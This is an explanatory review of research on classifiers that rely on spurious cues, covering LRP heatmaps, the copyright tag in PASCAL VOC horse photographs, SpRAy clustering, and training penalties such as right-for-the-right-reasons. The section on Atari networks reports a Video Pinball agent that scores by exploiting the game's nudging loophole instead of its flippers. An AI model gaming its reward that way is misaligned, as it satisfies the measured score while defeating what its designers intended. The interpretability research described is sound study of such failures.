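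The Fisher vector heatmaps use that setting even though it breaks conservation, so their pixel values are not exact portions of the score. Doing better than a random order shows that the heatmaps contain information about the classifier, but not that the brightest pixels always matter most.

### Nearly equal accuracy for horses

The benchmark measures each detector by its average precision. Test photographs are ranked by the detector's score, and a horse detector reaches 100 percent if every photograph with a horse ranks above every photograph without one. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45 percent and the network 81.60 percent. This gap was unusually small, because over all twenty classes the Fisher vector classifier averaged 59.99 percent and the network 72.12 percent. Someone comparing only the results for horses would conclude that the two had learned to recognize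 horses about equally well.

In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom-left corner, where a closer look revealed a small copyright tag. To find out whether this was a quirk of one photograph, Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of many horse photographs, and the bottom-left corner stood out again. Averaging often blurs heatmaps because animals and objects appear in different places, but the tag was always at or near the same spot.

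In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that the copyright tag, present on about a fifth of the horse photographs, appears in both the training and test sets, so using it raised the detector's test score. The tagged photographs came from a single horse-themed online collection, which explains why the tag was associated with horses. Many of the other horse photographs show jumping competitions, and the Fisher vector detector also used the hurdles as a cue. The pixels showing the horse itself received relatively little relevance.

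Lapuschkin and colleagues argued that the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade and probably still would have without methods such as LRP. Nobody can test that, and they conceded that a very attentive person might have spotted the tag, since it is plainly visible. But noticing it would not have shown that a classifier relied on it, and the network tested on the same photographs did not.

### Water under boats and the wool of sheep

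For boats, the Fisher vector classifier reached 70.88 percent and the network 77.20, a gap of about six points, compared with 25 or more for some other classes. The network's heatmaps were brightest on the boats, while the Fisher vector heatmaps were brightest on the water below them. The averaged heatmaps showed the same split, with the Fisher vector relevance along the bottom of the photograph and the network's in the middle.

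Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a boat below the horizon could receive negative relevance, meaning that it counted against the label "boat", because it covered part of the water. A person standing in front of the water also received strong negative relevance, although nearly a third of the boat photographs include a person. When the researchers tested a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the network, while the Fisher vector classifier labelled the photograph "aeroplane".

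Unlike the copyright tag, water is a normal part of the scene for most boats, so a detector that relies on it would keep working on many photographs from other sources. It would fail on boats in dry docks and, presumably, detect boats in photographs of empty lakes. In 2016 the group expected the detector's performance to fall drastically on boats out of the water. The single shipwreck photograph is consistent with that, but a proper estimate would need a set of such photographs.

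The classifiers also used different evidence for sheep, but there the difference already showed in their accuracy, which was 49.58 percent for the Fisher vector classifier and 74.04 percent for the network. The Fisher vector classifier responded to the texture of the wool but not to the animal's shape. It also gave positive relevance to the grass and negative relevance to a human face. The network's relevance followed the outline of the sheep. Part of the reason may be that the network received smaller images, in which wool is harder to make out. Wool is part of a sheep, so it is not a spurious cue like the copyright tag, but a detector that relies only on its texture could easily mistake a woollen blanket for the animal.

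### Measuring relevance outside the object

Individual heatmaps can mislead, because the researcher chooses which ones to show. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used the bounding boxes to calculate an outside-inside relevance ratio for every class:

*μ* = (Σ<sub>*q* ∈ *P*<sub>out</sub></sub> *R<sub>q</sub>* / |*P*<sub>out</sub>|) / (Σ<sub>*p* ∈ *P*<sub>in</sub></sub> *R<sub>p</sub>* / |*P*<sub>in</sub>|)

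*P*<sub>out</sub> and *P*<sub>in</sub> are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, and the bars give the number of pixels in each set. In the 2019 paper, only pixels with positive relevance count. A ratio of 1 means the average pixel outside the box is as relevant as the average pixel inside it, and a ratio near zero means nearly all the relevance lies within the box. The table gives the ratio and the average precision for five of the twenty classes.

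| Class | Precision, Fisher vector | Precision, network | Ratio, Fisher vector | Ratio, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Chair | 51.92% | 51.04% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Average of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Boats have the highest ratio of any class, which confirms the finding for them. Aeroplanes come second because the Fisher vector classifier used the sky. Both classifiers have a low ratio for sheep because the wool lies inside the bounding box, so a low ratio does not mean that a classifier recognizes the animal's shape.

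The ratio would not have exposed the horse detector, whose value of 0.40 is slightly below the Fisher vector average and lower than those of seven other classes. Four out of five horse photographs have no tag, which dilutes the tag's effect on the average. The network's aeroplane detector has the lowest ratio, but the group later found that it relied partly on the padding the researchers had added to the edges of the photographs. The ratio measures how much a detector uses the surroundings in general, so a small or occasional cue can easily go unnoticed.

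Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector classifier generally uses more context than the network. This holds on average, but the network has the higher ratio in eight of the twenty classes, including chairs, sofas and people. They attributed the high values for furniture to cluttered rooms in which several of these classes appear together. The comparison between the two classifiers is also inexact, because the Fisher vector heatmaps used the epsilon rule and spread relevance evenly over whole patches, some of which cross the edge of the box, while the network's heatmaps used the alpha-beta rule. The group also warned that a box around a slanted object, such as an aeroplane taking off, contains a lot of background.

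Accuracy did not reliably reveal how much the Fisher vector classifier used context. In the published figures, the correlation between its ratio and its average precision is −0.06 over all twenty classes and −0.47 without boats and aeroplanes, which the 2019 paper treats as outliers. In the other eighteen classes, the classifier tended to do worse when it used more context, but boats and aeroplanes were among both its more accurate classes and those where it used context most.

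### Cutting out the tag and pasting it on a car

In 2016 the group removed the tag from a horse photograph and compared the heatmaps before and after. The Fisher vector heatmap changed completely, while the network's heatmap hardly changed. They inferred that the Fisher vector classifier's predictions would get worse without the tag.

In the 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from the horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized a horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse. When they added the tag to the same image, it detected one. The main text describes this as a change from "car" to "horse", but each class has its own detector, so the result shows only that the horse detector's answer changed, not that the car detector's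 did.

Removing the tag shows that the detector needed it to recognize that horse, and adding it shows that the tag can produce a false detection, either by itself or together with the background. Horses often stand on grass, so the detector may also have responded to meadows. In that case, the car image may have been close to the detection threshold before the tag was added, and the tag alone might not have caused a false detection in a photo of a car on a city street. Pasting other small text into the same corner would have helped show whether the detector responded to this particular tag or to lettering in general.

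These edits are the strongest part of the study because they do not depend on LRP. Other researchers have since questioned how faithfully LRP heatmaps reflect a model, but the detector's answer changed with the tag whether or not the heatmap was accurate. The husky experiment did not include a test of this kind.

The edits in the two papers concern individual photographs. To get evidence about the whole class, Lapuschkin and colleagues split the test set's horse photographs into tagged and untagged groups and measured how many each classifier found. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both groups. Tagged photographs come from one source and might have been easier in other ways, such as clearer poses, but then the network should have done better on them too.

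The 2019 paper overstates the problem when it says that the Fisher vector classifier is likely not to detect horses in real-world data. A detector that responded only to the tag would rank a fifth of the horse photographs first and the rest in no particular order, which would give it an average precision far below 80 percent. The classifier must therefore have found many untagged horses by other cues, including hurdles, which would also be missing from most photographs of horses in a field. The group did not test it on horse photographs from another source, so it is unknown how far its accuracy would drop.

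### Why the network ignored the tag

In 2016 the group attributed the difference mainly to depth, arguing that the Fisher vector classifier uses context to make up for its lack of layers. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from the effects of several other differences between the two classifiers.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the training data as one reason for the difference between the two classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the 2007 benchmark. The network had already learned to distinguish 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a much larger collection, before the group adapted it with photographs from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. The ImageNet categories include zebras and sorrel horses, so the network began with features that respond to horse-like animals. Lapuschkin and colleagues also noted that the Fisher vector classifier summarizes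 each part of the photograph separately, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same place.

The image size may matter as well. The Fisher vector classifier worked on photographs up to 480 pixels wide. The network received a version shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side, and for the heatmaps the group then cropped this to the central 227 by 227 pixels, as Bach and colleagues describe in the preprint. The crop removed about 14 pixels, or nearly 6 percent of the width, from each side. Depending on where the tag begins, the network may have received only part of it, in lettering too small to make out. Its lack of response to the tag would then be weaker evidence about what it had learned.

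Training a network from scratch on the 2007 photographs at full size would help separate these explanations. The group compared three networks on ImageNet and found that the deepest, GoogLeNet, used the least context, but noted that it also had different types of layers. A deep network trained on too few photographs might still learn the tag as well.

The study therefore firmly establishes that one detector, of a type that deep networks were already replacing, relied on a cue that nobody had planted. It provides less evidence about how well heatmaps would help other people find such cues, because the people reading these heatmaps had invented the method and had a second, more accurate classifier for comparison. Even so, they missed the network's use of the padding around aeroplanes when they checked the heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand.

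## Searching a whole dataset for strategies nobody suspected

At ten seconds each, reading heatmaps for all 9,963 photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 would take one person nearly 28 hours. They would also have to notice when the same odd detail recurred, possibly hundreds of pictures apart. Ribeiro and colleagues chose a few explanations worth reading, while Lapuschkin and colleagues had a computer sort all the heatmaps into groups that a person could inspect one at a time.

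### Choosing a few varied explanations

SP-LIME, the procedure that picked the varied messages in the 2016 human studies, assumes that a person will read only a fixed number of explanations, the budget *B*. It works as follows:

1. LIME explains every example. The absolute weights go into a table *W* with one row per example and one column per feature, which for text means one column per word.
2. Each feature *j* gets an importance score, the square root of its column total: *I<sub>j</sub>* = √(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *W<sub>ij</sub>*).
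3. The coverage of a set of examples is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations.
4. SP-LIME picks the example with the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the example that raises coverage most, until it has *B* examples.

Suppose LIME has explained five messages and every word in an explanation has a weight of 1. "Posting" appears in four explanations, "Host" in three, "God" in two and "Bible" in one. Their importance scores are the square roots of these counts, or 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 1.

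| Message | Words in its explanation | Coverage on its own | Coverage it adds after message 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host | 3.73 | |
| 2 | Posting, Host | 3.73 | 0 |
| 3 | Posting, Host | 3.73 | 0 |
| 4 | Posting, God | 3.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | God, Bible | 2.41 | 2.41 |

With a budget of two, SP-LIME picks messages 1 and 5, which together show all four words. A random pair would have identical explanations three times out of ten.

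Finding the best set takes too much computation for large collections. The step-by-step choice reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the best coverage. This guarantee holds because an explanation never adds more coverage after the set has grown than it would have added before. In the study where workers repaired a text classifier, they removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the messages and 157 when the messages were chosen at random.

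SP-LIME has drawbacks for finding rare cues in photographs. A word that appears in 100 explanations has ten times the importance of a word that appears in one, so the budget of explanations may run out before the rare word comes up. Photographs also have no shared columns, because superpixels differ from photo to photo. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by features such as colour, but left this to future work. Explaining 1,000 photos at their speed of ten minutes each would also have taken about a week.

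### Grouping heatmaps by similarity

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, compares the heatmaps themselves and therefore needs no named features. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph of the class.
2. Shrink all heatmaps to one size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance within each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
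3. Link each heatmap to the few heatmaps most similar to it. With *n* photographs, the number of these neighbours is log(*n*).
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links, sort them from smallest to largest, and look for a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.
5. Divide the heatmaps into that many clusters and inspect examples from each.

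The matrix is *L* = *D* − *W*. Here *W* has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and *D* lists how many links each heatmap has. An eigenvalue of *L* is a number *λ* for which *Lx* = *λx*, where *x* assigns one value to each heatmap. If the squares of these values add up to 1, then

*λ* = Σ (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>*)²

where the sum covers all linked pairs. So *λ* is zero only if linked heatmaps always share the same value. With two completely separate groups, each group can have its own value, which produces two zero eigenvalues. Three separate groups produce three.

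In this example, three heatmaps are bright in the bottom-left corner and three are bright in the middle. Each is linked to the other two of its kind. The table shows how the eigenvalues change as links appear between the two kinds.

| Links between the two kinds | Eigenvalues | Jump after the second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | from 0 to 3 |
| One | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | from 0.44 to 3 |
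| Three, one for each heatmap | 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | from 2 to 3 |

In the first two rows, the jump clearly indicates two clusters. In the last row, the groups overlap so much that no gap stands out. Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so the researchers looked for eigenvalues close to zero. They also used a normalized version of *L* so they could compare classes with different numbers of photographs.

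### Four strategies for "horse"

For the horse photographs, the eigenvalues of the Fisher vector heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies: the horse and its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the copyright tag in portrait-format photographs, and the copyright tag in landscape-format photographs. The tag probably forms two clusters because it lands on a different part of the grid in each format. The deep network's heatmaps formed a single group, and so did the photographs. Clustering the photographs sorted them by scene and colour and did not separate the tagged ones.

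According to the paper, SpRAy provides this summary without human interaction, but a person had to look at the clusters to see what they had in common. The group already knew about the tag, so the horse result is a successful check of the method, not a discovery.

Researchers can also use SpRAy to choose which classes to examine first. When the group ranked all 20 classes by the second eigenvalue of the Fisher vector heatmaps, horses had the lowest value and boats the next lowest, with a noticeable gap before cars. Comparing the two classifiers' accuracy would have pointed to birds, dogs and sheep instead, because the two were almost equally accurate on horses.

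Splitting the test photographs by a suspected cue can also wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on that cue. Both classifiers found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but in the heatmaps the network's relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees. Photographers tend to take jumping horses from the front, so the horses appear upright, and the network did well on upright horses.

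### The padding around aeroplanes

SpRAy's real discovery was in the deep network, whose heatmaps for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. One small cluster contained photographs with relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. After the final crop, a photograph in the common 4:3 format has about 18 rows of padding at the top and another 18 at the bottom. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, these strips are usually plain blue.

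To check this, the group replaced the repeated pixels in the aeroplane photographs and measured the average change in the detector's score:

- Random noise lowered the score most.
- A random plain colour lowered it less than noise did.
- Sky blue lowered it less than either a random colour or cropping the photograph to a square.
- Filling the strips with a mirror image of the photograph also lowered it.

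They then repeated the test on photographs without aeroplanes. Padding with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The effect was larger for about 3,800 landscape photographs, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for about 900 portrait photographs, which need it at the sides. Like the tag edits, these tests do not depend on accurate heatmaps, but they measure changes in the score, not how many aeroplanes the detector missed or falsely reported. The group warned that a camera pointed at the sky might cause many false detections, but did not test this.

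The padding finding does not overturn the group's 2016 conclusion that the deep network generally relies on the objects themselves, since most of the relevance still falls on the aeroplane. But it shows that the network was not free of Clever Hans behaviour. The 2019 paper's appendix is inconsistent on this point. It introduces the network as having none of the Fisher vector classifier's shortcomings, but later describes the padding.

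### Heatmaps of game-playing networks

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied neural networks that had learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, with the game score as the reward. The networks saw only the last four frames of the screen. LRP produced a heatmap for each chosen action.

In Video Pinball, the flippers at the bottom of the table received no relevance. The network played entirely by nudging the table, which the game permits up to a limit. It moved the ball through a lane at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then steered it to a lane on the left where it could score repeatedly. On a real pinball machine, that much shaking would soon end the ball. The strategy exploits a loophole in the game rather than a spurious cue, because the points are real and the network did what its training rewarded. According to the paper, the heatmaps reveal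 the strategy after one game, whereas an observer would need to watch many, though a log of the network's button presses would presumably have revealed it too.

For Breakout, the group tracked how relevance shifted during training. They saved the network after each of 200 training periods and gave all the saved versions the same 500 moments from a game. For each object on the screen they calculated

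*r* = (share of the total relevance that falls on the object) / (share of the screen that the object covers)

so that *r* = 1 means an object gets no more than its area would suggest. Relevance rose first on the ball and a few periods later on the paddle. After roughly 40 periods the networks began to dig tunnels through the sides of the brick wall, which lets the ball bounce behind it and score without further effort. The tunnel's relevance grew until about the 80th period and then levelled off. The curves show averages over six separately trained networks. Input gradients never marked the tunnel in any of the six.

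The order fits how hard it is to connect each object to the score, but the finding comes from one game. Learning in this order also did not guarantee flexible play. After losing a ball, the fully trained network sometimes failed to press the button that launches the next one, and only a random action could then restart the game.

When the group applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of play from each game, the clusters matched the phases the group had already seen. In Pinball, the network worked on the right-hand lane for about 30 percent of the recording and on the left-hand lane for about half.

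### A thousand classes at once

Reading the eigenvalues by eye is manageable for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet, so Anders, Weber and colleagues gave each class a single score in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020). They divided each class's heatmaps into clusters in several ways, measured how far apart the clusters were compared with the spread inside them, and averaged the results. A high score means the classifier uses clearly different evidence for different photographs of the same class.

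The researchers tested the score on images of handwritten digits that they had altered themselves. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20 percent of that digit's training images and trained a separate network. Six of the ten networks got a high score. Five of those six fell below 30 percent accuracy when the researchers coloured every test image, compared with 98 to 99 percent on ordinary ones. The method missed a network that had learned the colour of the digit 8. That network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, yet its score was close to zero.

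On ImageNet, the researchers ranked the classes by score for a widely used network, VGG16. They then looked by hand for suspicious cues in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, the ranking agreed well with their judgement. In the other two samples it did little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained suspicious cues. The same people designed the score and made the judgements, which they acknowledged were subjective.

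The clusters contained several cues that nobody had planted:

- "garbage truck" had a watermark that appeared in the same form on many photographs.
- "carton" had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle and another in Latin letters at the bottom right. The Latin one also appeared in other classes.
- "stole" had a group of photographs in which the relevance lay on the head of a shop mannequin.
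- "mountain bike" had a grey border with a watermark.
- "laptop" had many copies of nearly the same computer-generated lid.

A person still has to judge the clusters, as the "swimming trunks" class shows. The two clusters that stood out most contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, and the researchers regarded only this one as a Clever Hans cue. That cluster stood out best in an intermediate layer of the network, not in the pixel heatmaps. Not everyone would agree on what counts as a Clever Hans cue, since mannequins often do wear stoles and hurdles often do accompany horses.

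Anders and colleagues proposed two ways of removing a cue. One method adds it to images of all classes and continues training, so that it no longer predicts any particular class. The other needs no retraining. It finds the direction *v*, a list of numbers of length 1, that best separates the network's internal values for images with and without the cue, and then inserts a step that replaces the values *x* of every image with

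*h*(*x*) = *x* − (*v*·*x* − *v*·*z*) *v*

where *z* is the average for images without the cue. If clean images average 1 along *v* and a watermarked image has 8, this step subtracts 7 in that direction and leaves everything else unchanged. It assumes that the network stores no useful information along *v*. If the same direction also helped it recognize trucks, that information would disappear together with the watermark. The paper reports that the methods significantly reduce a model's Clever Hans behaviour. Besides ImageNet, the group analysed a collection of face photographs and one of skin lesions.

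### Cues that form no cluster

Clustering heatmaps works best for a cue that always appears in the same place. Suppose each heatmap has a single relevant cell with the value 1. The Euclidean distance between two heatmaps is 0 if the cell is the same and 1.41 if it is different, even if the two cells are neighbours. If photographers put a tag in random positions, its heatmaps could therefore be too scattered to form a cluster. Analysing intermediate layers may help, because a network can represent a pattern similarly in those layers wherever the pattern appears in the image.

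A cue that affects every photograph is also hard to find with SpRAy. If all the horse photographs had a tag and the detector looked only at the tag, the heatmaps would form a single cluster, just as they did for the network that recognized the animals. Reading a few heatmaps would expose that detector. SpRAy is most useful when a cue affects a minority of the photographs and a small sample would probably miss it.

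Diffuse cues, such as faint noise or the sharpness of the whole picture, leave no bright spot on a heatmap to compare. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested converting heatmaps into spatial frequencies, which separate fine detail from broad shapes, before clustering them. Later work used frequencies to explain a model's decisions, but without clustering.

### Models trained without labels

Many image classifiers now build on a large model that has learned to turn an image into a list of numbers by training on unlabelled or captioned pictures. A developer then trains a small classifier on those numbers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for spurious cues in the large model itself, because every classifier built on it could inherit them.

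The researchers measured the similarity of two images by multiplying the lists of numbers representing them, number by number, and adding up the products. To explain the score, they computed an LRP heatmap of each number for both images and multiplied every pixel's share in one image by every pixel's share in the other. Adding up each pixel pair's products across all the numbers shows which pairs of image regions make the images similar.

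One test used PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images with captions. The group combined chest X-rays from an established American collection, none showing COVID-19, with a newer collection from patients with and without the disease. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6 percent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. On the newer collection alone, it reached 75.2 percent and wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 percent of the patients without it, though that rate is uncertain because it represents only 10 of 25 patients. In the two pairs of COVID-19 images the group showed, the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays. The error rates fit the explanation that the classifier relied on such text, but they would also fit any other difference between the two collections.

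Tests with ordinary photographs gave clearer evidence. The group trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish on top of several models. CLIP had been trained on captioned images, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins had been trained to match differently cropped versions of the same photograph. For comparison, the group also used a network of the same design trained on labels. In the changed tests, the researchers added a logo to every truck photograph, and for fish they kept only photographs with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

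| Model | Task | Original test | Changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Trained with labels | Trucks | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| SimCLR | Fish | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Fish | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | Fish | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The similarity explanations had highlighted logos for CLIP and people in the fish photographs. The comparison network also lost 2 points on the fish photographs with people, so those photographs may be harder to classify. That difficulty could account for more than half of SimCLR's loss but not for most of Barlow Twins'. When the researchers removed the internal CLIP features that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0 percent, with no loss on the original photographs.

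They also tested anomaly detectors, which learn from pictures of flawless factory products and flag anything unusual. A simple detector that compares each new picture with its nearest training pictures scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, but it responded partly to very fine detail across the background. When the researchers shrank the photographs with a smoother method, the score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 percent, even though the picture quality had improved. Blurring every picture before the detector processed it brought the score to 0.93.

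Calling this a Clever Hans effect stretches the term, because the fine detail was not a proxy for a label. The smoother method lowered the anomaly scores of all the pictures, so a lower threshold might also have recovered some of the missed defects. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning, although Kauffmann and colleagues describe their own work as the first to show them. In the 2020 study, every detector relied on the wrong evidence in at least some cases, each in its own way, and combining several detectors reduced the problem.

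## Training experiments that penalize the wrong reason

Workers repaired the text classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues by marking misleading words, which the researchers then deleted from the training data. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the data unchanged. They instead marked the parts of each input that should not matter and penalized the classifier during training for being sensitive to them.

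### The annotation mask and the three-part loss

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers, or parameters, to minimize a quantity called the loss. Ross and colleagues used a loss with three terms:

*L* = −Σ<sub>*n*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *y<sub>nk</sub>* log *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* + *λ*<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>*n*</sub> Σ<sub>*d*</sub> (*A<sub>nd</sub>* · ∂/∂*x<sub>nd</sub>* Σ<sub>*k*</sub> log *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>*)² + *λ*<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *θ<sub>i</sub>*²

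Here *n* runs over the training examples, *k* over the classes and *d* over the input features, such as pixels.

- The "right answers" term is the usual loss for classifiers. *y<sub>nk</sub>* is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the predicted probability. An example costs 0.105 if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives it 0.1.
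- The "right reasons" term contains the annotation mask *A*, which has a 1 for every feature that a person has marked as irrelevant and a 0 for every other feature. The term adds up the squared input gradients of the marked features.
- The last term adds up the squared parameters *θ<sub>i</sub>*, a common way of keeping them small.

The constants *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set the weights of the second and third terms. Each example has its own row in the mask, so the marked region can differ between images. An example whose row is all zeros adds no penalty, so people do not have to annotate every example.

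Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. They chose a penalty over deleting the marked features because human annotations may be imprecise. Training needs an explanation of every example on every pass through the data, and input gradients are fast enough for this. On a laptop, LIME took 2.6 seconds to explain one 20 Newsgroups message, while an input gradient took about half a millisecond.

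Suppose a classifier with two classes and one weight per feature gives one class the probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*w*·*x* + *b*)</sup>) and the other 1 − *p*. The gradient of log *p* is (1 − *p*)*w*, and the gradient of log(1 − *p*) is −*pw*. Their sum is (1 − 2*p*)*w*, so the penalty adds *λ*<sub>1</sub>(1 − 2*p*)²*w<sub>d</sub>*² to the loss for a marked feature with weight *w<sub>d</sub>*. With a weight of 2 and *p* = 0.9, that is (−0.8 × 2)² = 2.56 times *λ*<sub>1</sub>. At *p* = 0.5 the penalty is zero, however large the weight.

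The table compares this with a penalty on the log probability of the predicted class alone. Both columns are for a weight of 2, in multiples of *λ*<sub>1</sub>.

| Probability of the predicted class | Penalty, both classes summed | Penalty, predicted class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 3.84 | 0.0004 |

Ross and colleagues reported only that the summed penalty gave slightly more stable results than the single-class penalty. The difference could be large for a Clever Hans classifier, because a reliable cue pushes its predictions close to certainty, where the single-class penalty almost disappears.

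Ross and colleagues set *λ*<sub>1</sub> to 1,000 in most experiments. In the example, the marked feature would then add 2,560 to the loss, while the term for the right answer would add 0.105. For the two to be equal at *p* = 0.9, the feature's weight would have to shrink to about 0.013. A classifier that can recognize the class by other features would lose little accuracy from this. One that cannot may lower its loss by giving every example a probability of 0.5, and Ross and colleagues found that their network did no better than guessing when *λ*<sub>1</sub> was too large.

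Developers usually choose constants like *λ*<sub>1</sub> by held-out accuracy, but here that would favour a classifier that uses the cue. Ross and colleagues recommended raising *λ*<sub>1</sub> until the first two terms are about equal. In their test, accuracy on data without the misleading cue was highest around that setting, and values ten times larger or smaller made little difference.

### Three datasets with a known cue

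Ross and colleagues tested the mask on three datasets they had constructed, each time with a small neural network.

Decoy MNIST adds a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25 times the digit, so a 0 had a shade of 255 and a 7 a shade of 80. In the test images, the shade was random. On ordinary MNIST, the network reached 98 percent accuracy in training and 96 percent on the test. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6 percent in training but only 55 percent on the test. Masking the squares returned test accuracy to the ordinary baseline.

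The Iris-Cancer dataset joins measurements of 100 flowers from two species to measurements of 100 breast tumours, so that the species predicts the diagnosis. Removing the four flower measurements from the test data lowered the network's average accuracy from 92 to 81 percent. After training that penalized reliance on those four measurements, accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them. Input gradients pointed to the flower measurements, but LIME would not have revealed this cue, because it identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data.

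Toy Color consists of images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule is enough to tell the classes apart, but the network learned the corner rule every time. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a general tendency of networks to learn whichever rule is easier, and the corners can match in only 4 ways while the top pixels can differ in 24. Penalizing the network for relying on the corners made it switch rules, and it used a mixture of both during the transition. The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5 percent of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated images.

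A mask can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. When Ross and colleagues masked everything except the corners, the network reached 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask.

These experiments show that a developer who knows where a cue is can train a network to ignore it. They do not test whether anyone would have found the cue, because Ross and colleagues had planted the cues, masked them without error and built test sets that lacked them. On 20 Newsgroups, a dataset with flaws that nobody had planted, Ross and colleagues compared explanation methods but did not report training with a mask.

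They also acknowledged two limits of the method. A mask is hard to specify when individual features mean nothing to people, as with pixels or the numbers that represent words inside a network. Input gradients can also be zero far from the boundary between two classes, a weakness similar to one Baehrens and colleagues had noted.

### Finding another explanation without a mask

For cases where nobody knows the right reason, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation:

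1. Train a classifier without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradients for all training examples, and mark every feature whose gradient is at least two thirds as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new classifier with these features masked.
4. Add the new classifier's strongest features to the mask and repeat, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

The procedure produces a series of classifiers that use different evidence, and an expert can choose among them. On Toy Color, it found the corner rule, then the top-row rule, and then nothing better than guessing. On Iris-Cancer, the later classifiers relied less on the flowers and did better on the test without them. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the ordinary accuracy, but by the last repetition the network had begun to use the squares again in some images. On 20 Newsgroups, test accuracy was unstable.

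This comes closer to discovering the cue than the mask experiments did, since Ross and colleagues did not tell the procedure where the cue was. But it masks whatever the previous classifier used, including good evidence, and it does not identify which classifier in the series is sound. Ross and colleagues could tell from their special test sets, but someone without such a test would have to recognize the fault from the explanations.

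### Skin lesions and coloured digits

Rieger, Singh and colleagues replaced the input gradient with contextual decomposition in *Interpretations are Useful* (2019). Contextual decomposition splits a class score into the contribution of a chosen group of features and the contribution of everything else, tracking both layer by layer through the network. The penalty is the distance between the group's contribution and a target value, set to zero for a spurious cue. This method needs only slightly more memory than ordinary training, whereas penalizing input gradients more than doubles memory use because it requires computing the gradient of a gradient.

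They tested it on a flaw already present in the data. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, about half of the benign lesions have a colourful patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones do. A program found the patches by looking for colours very different from a typical light skin tone, a rule that would need changing for darker skin. The table gives results for test photographs without patches. F1 measures how well a classifier finds one class without false alarms, and AUC is the chance that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

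| Training | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, leaving out photographs with patches | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.61 | 0.89 |

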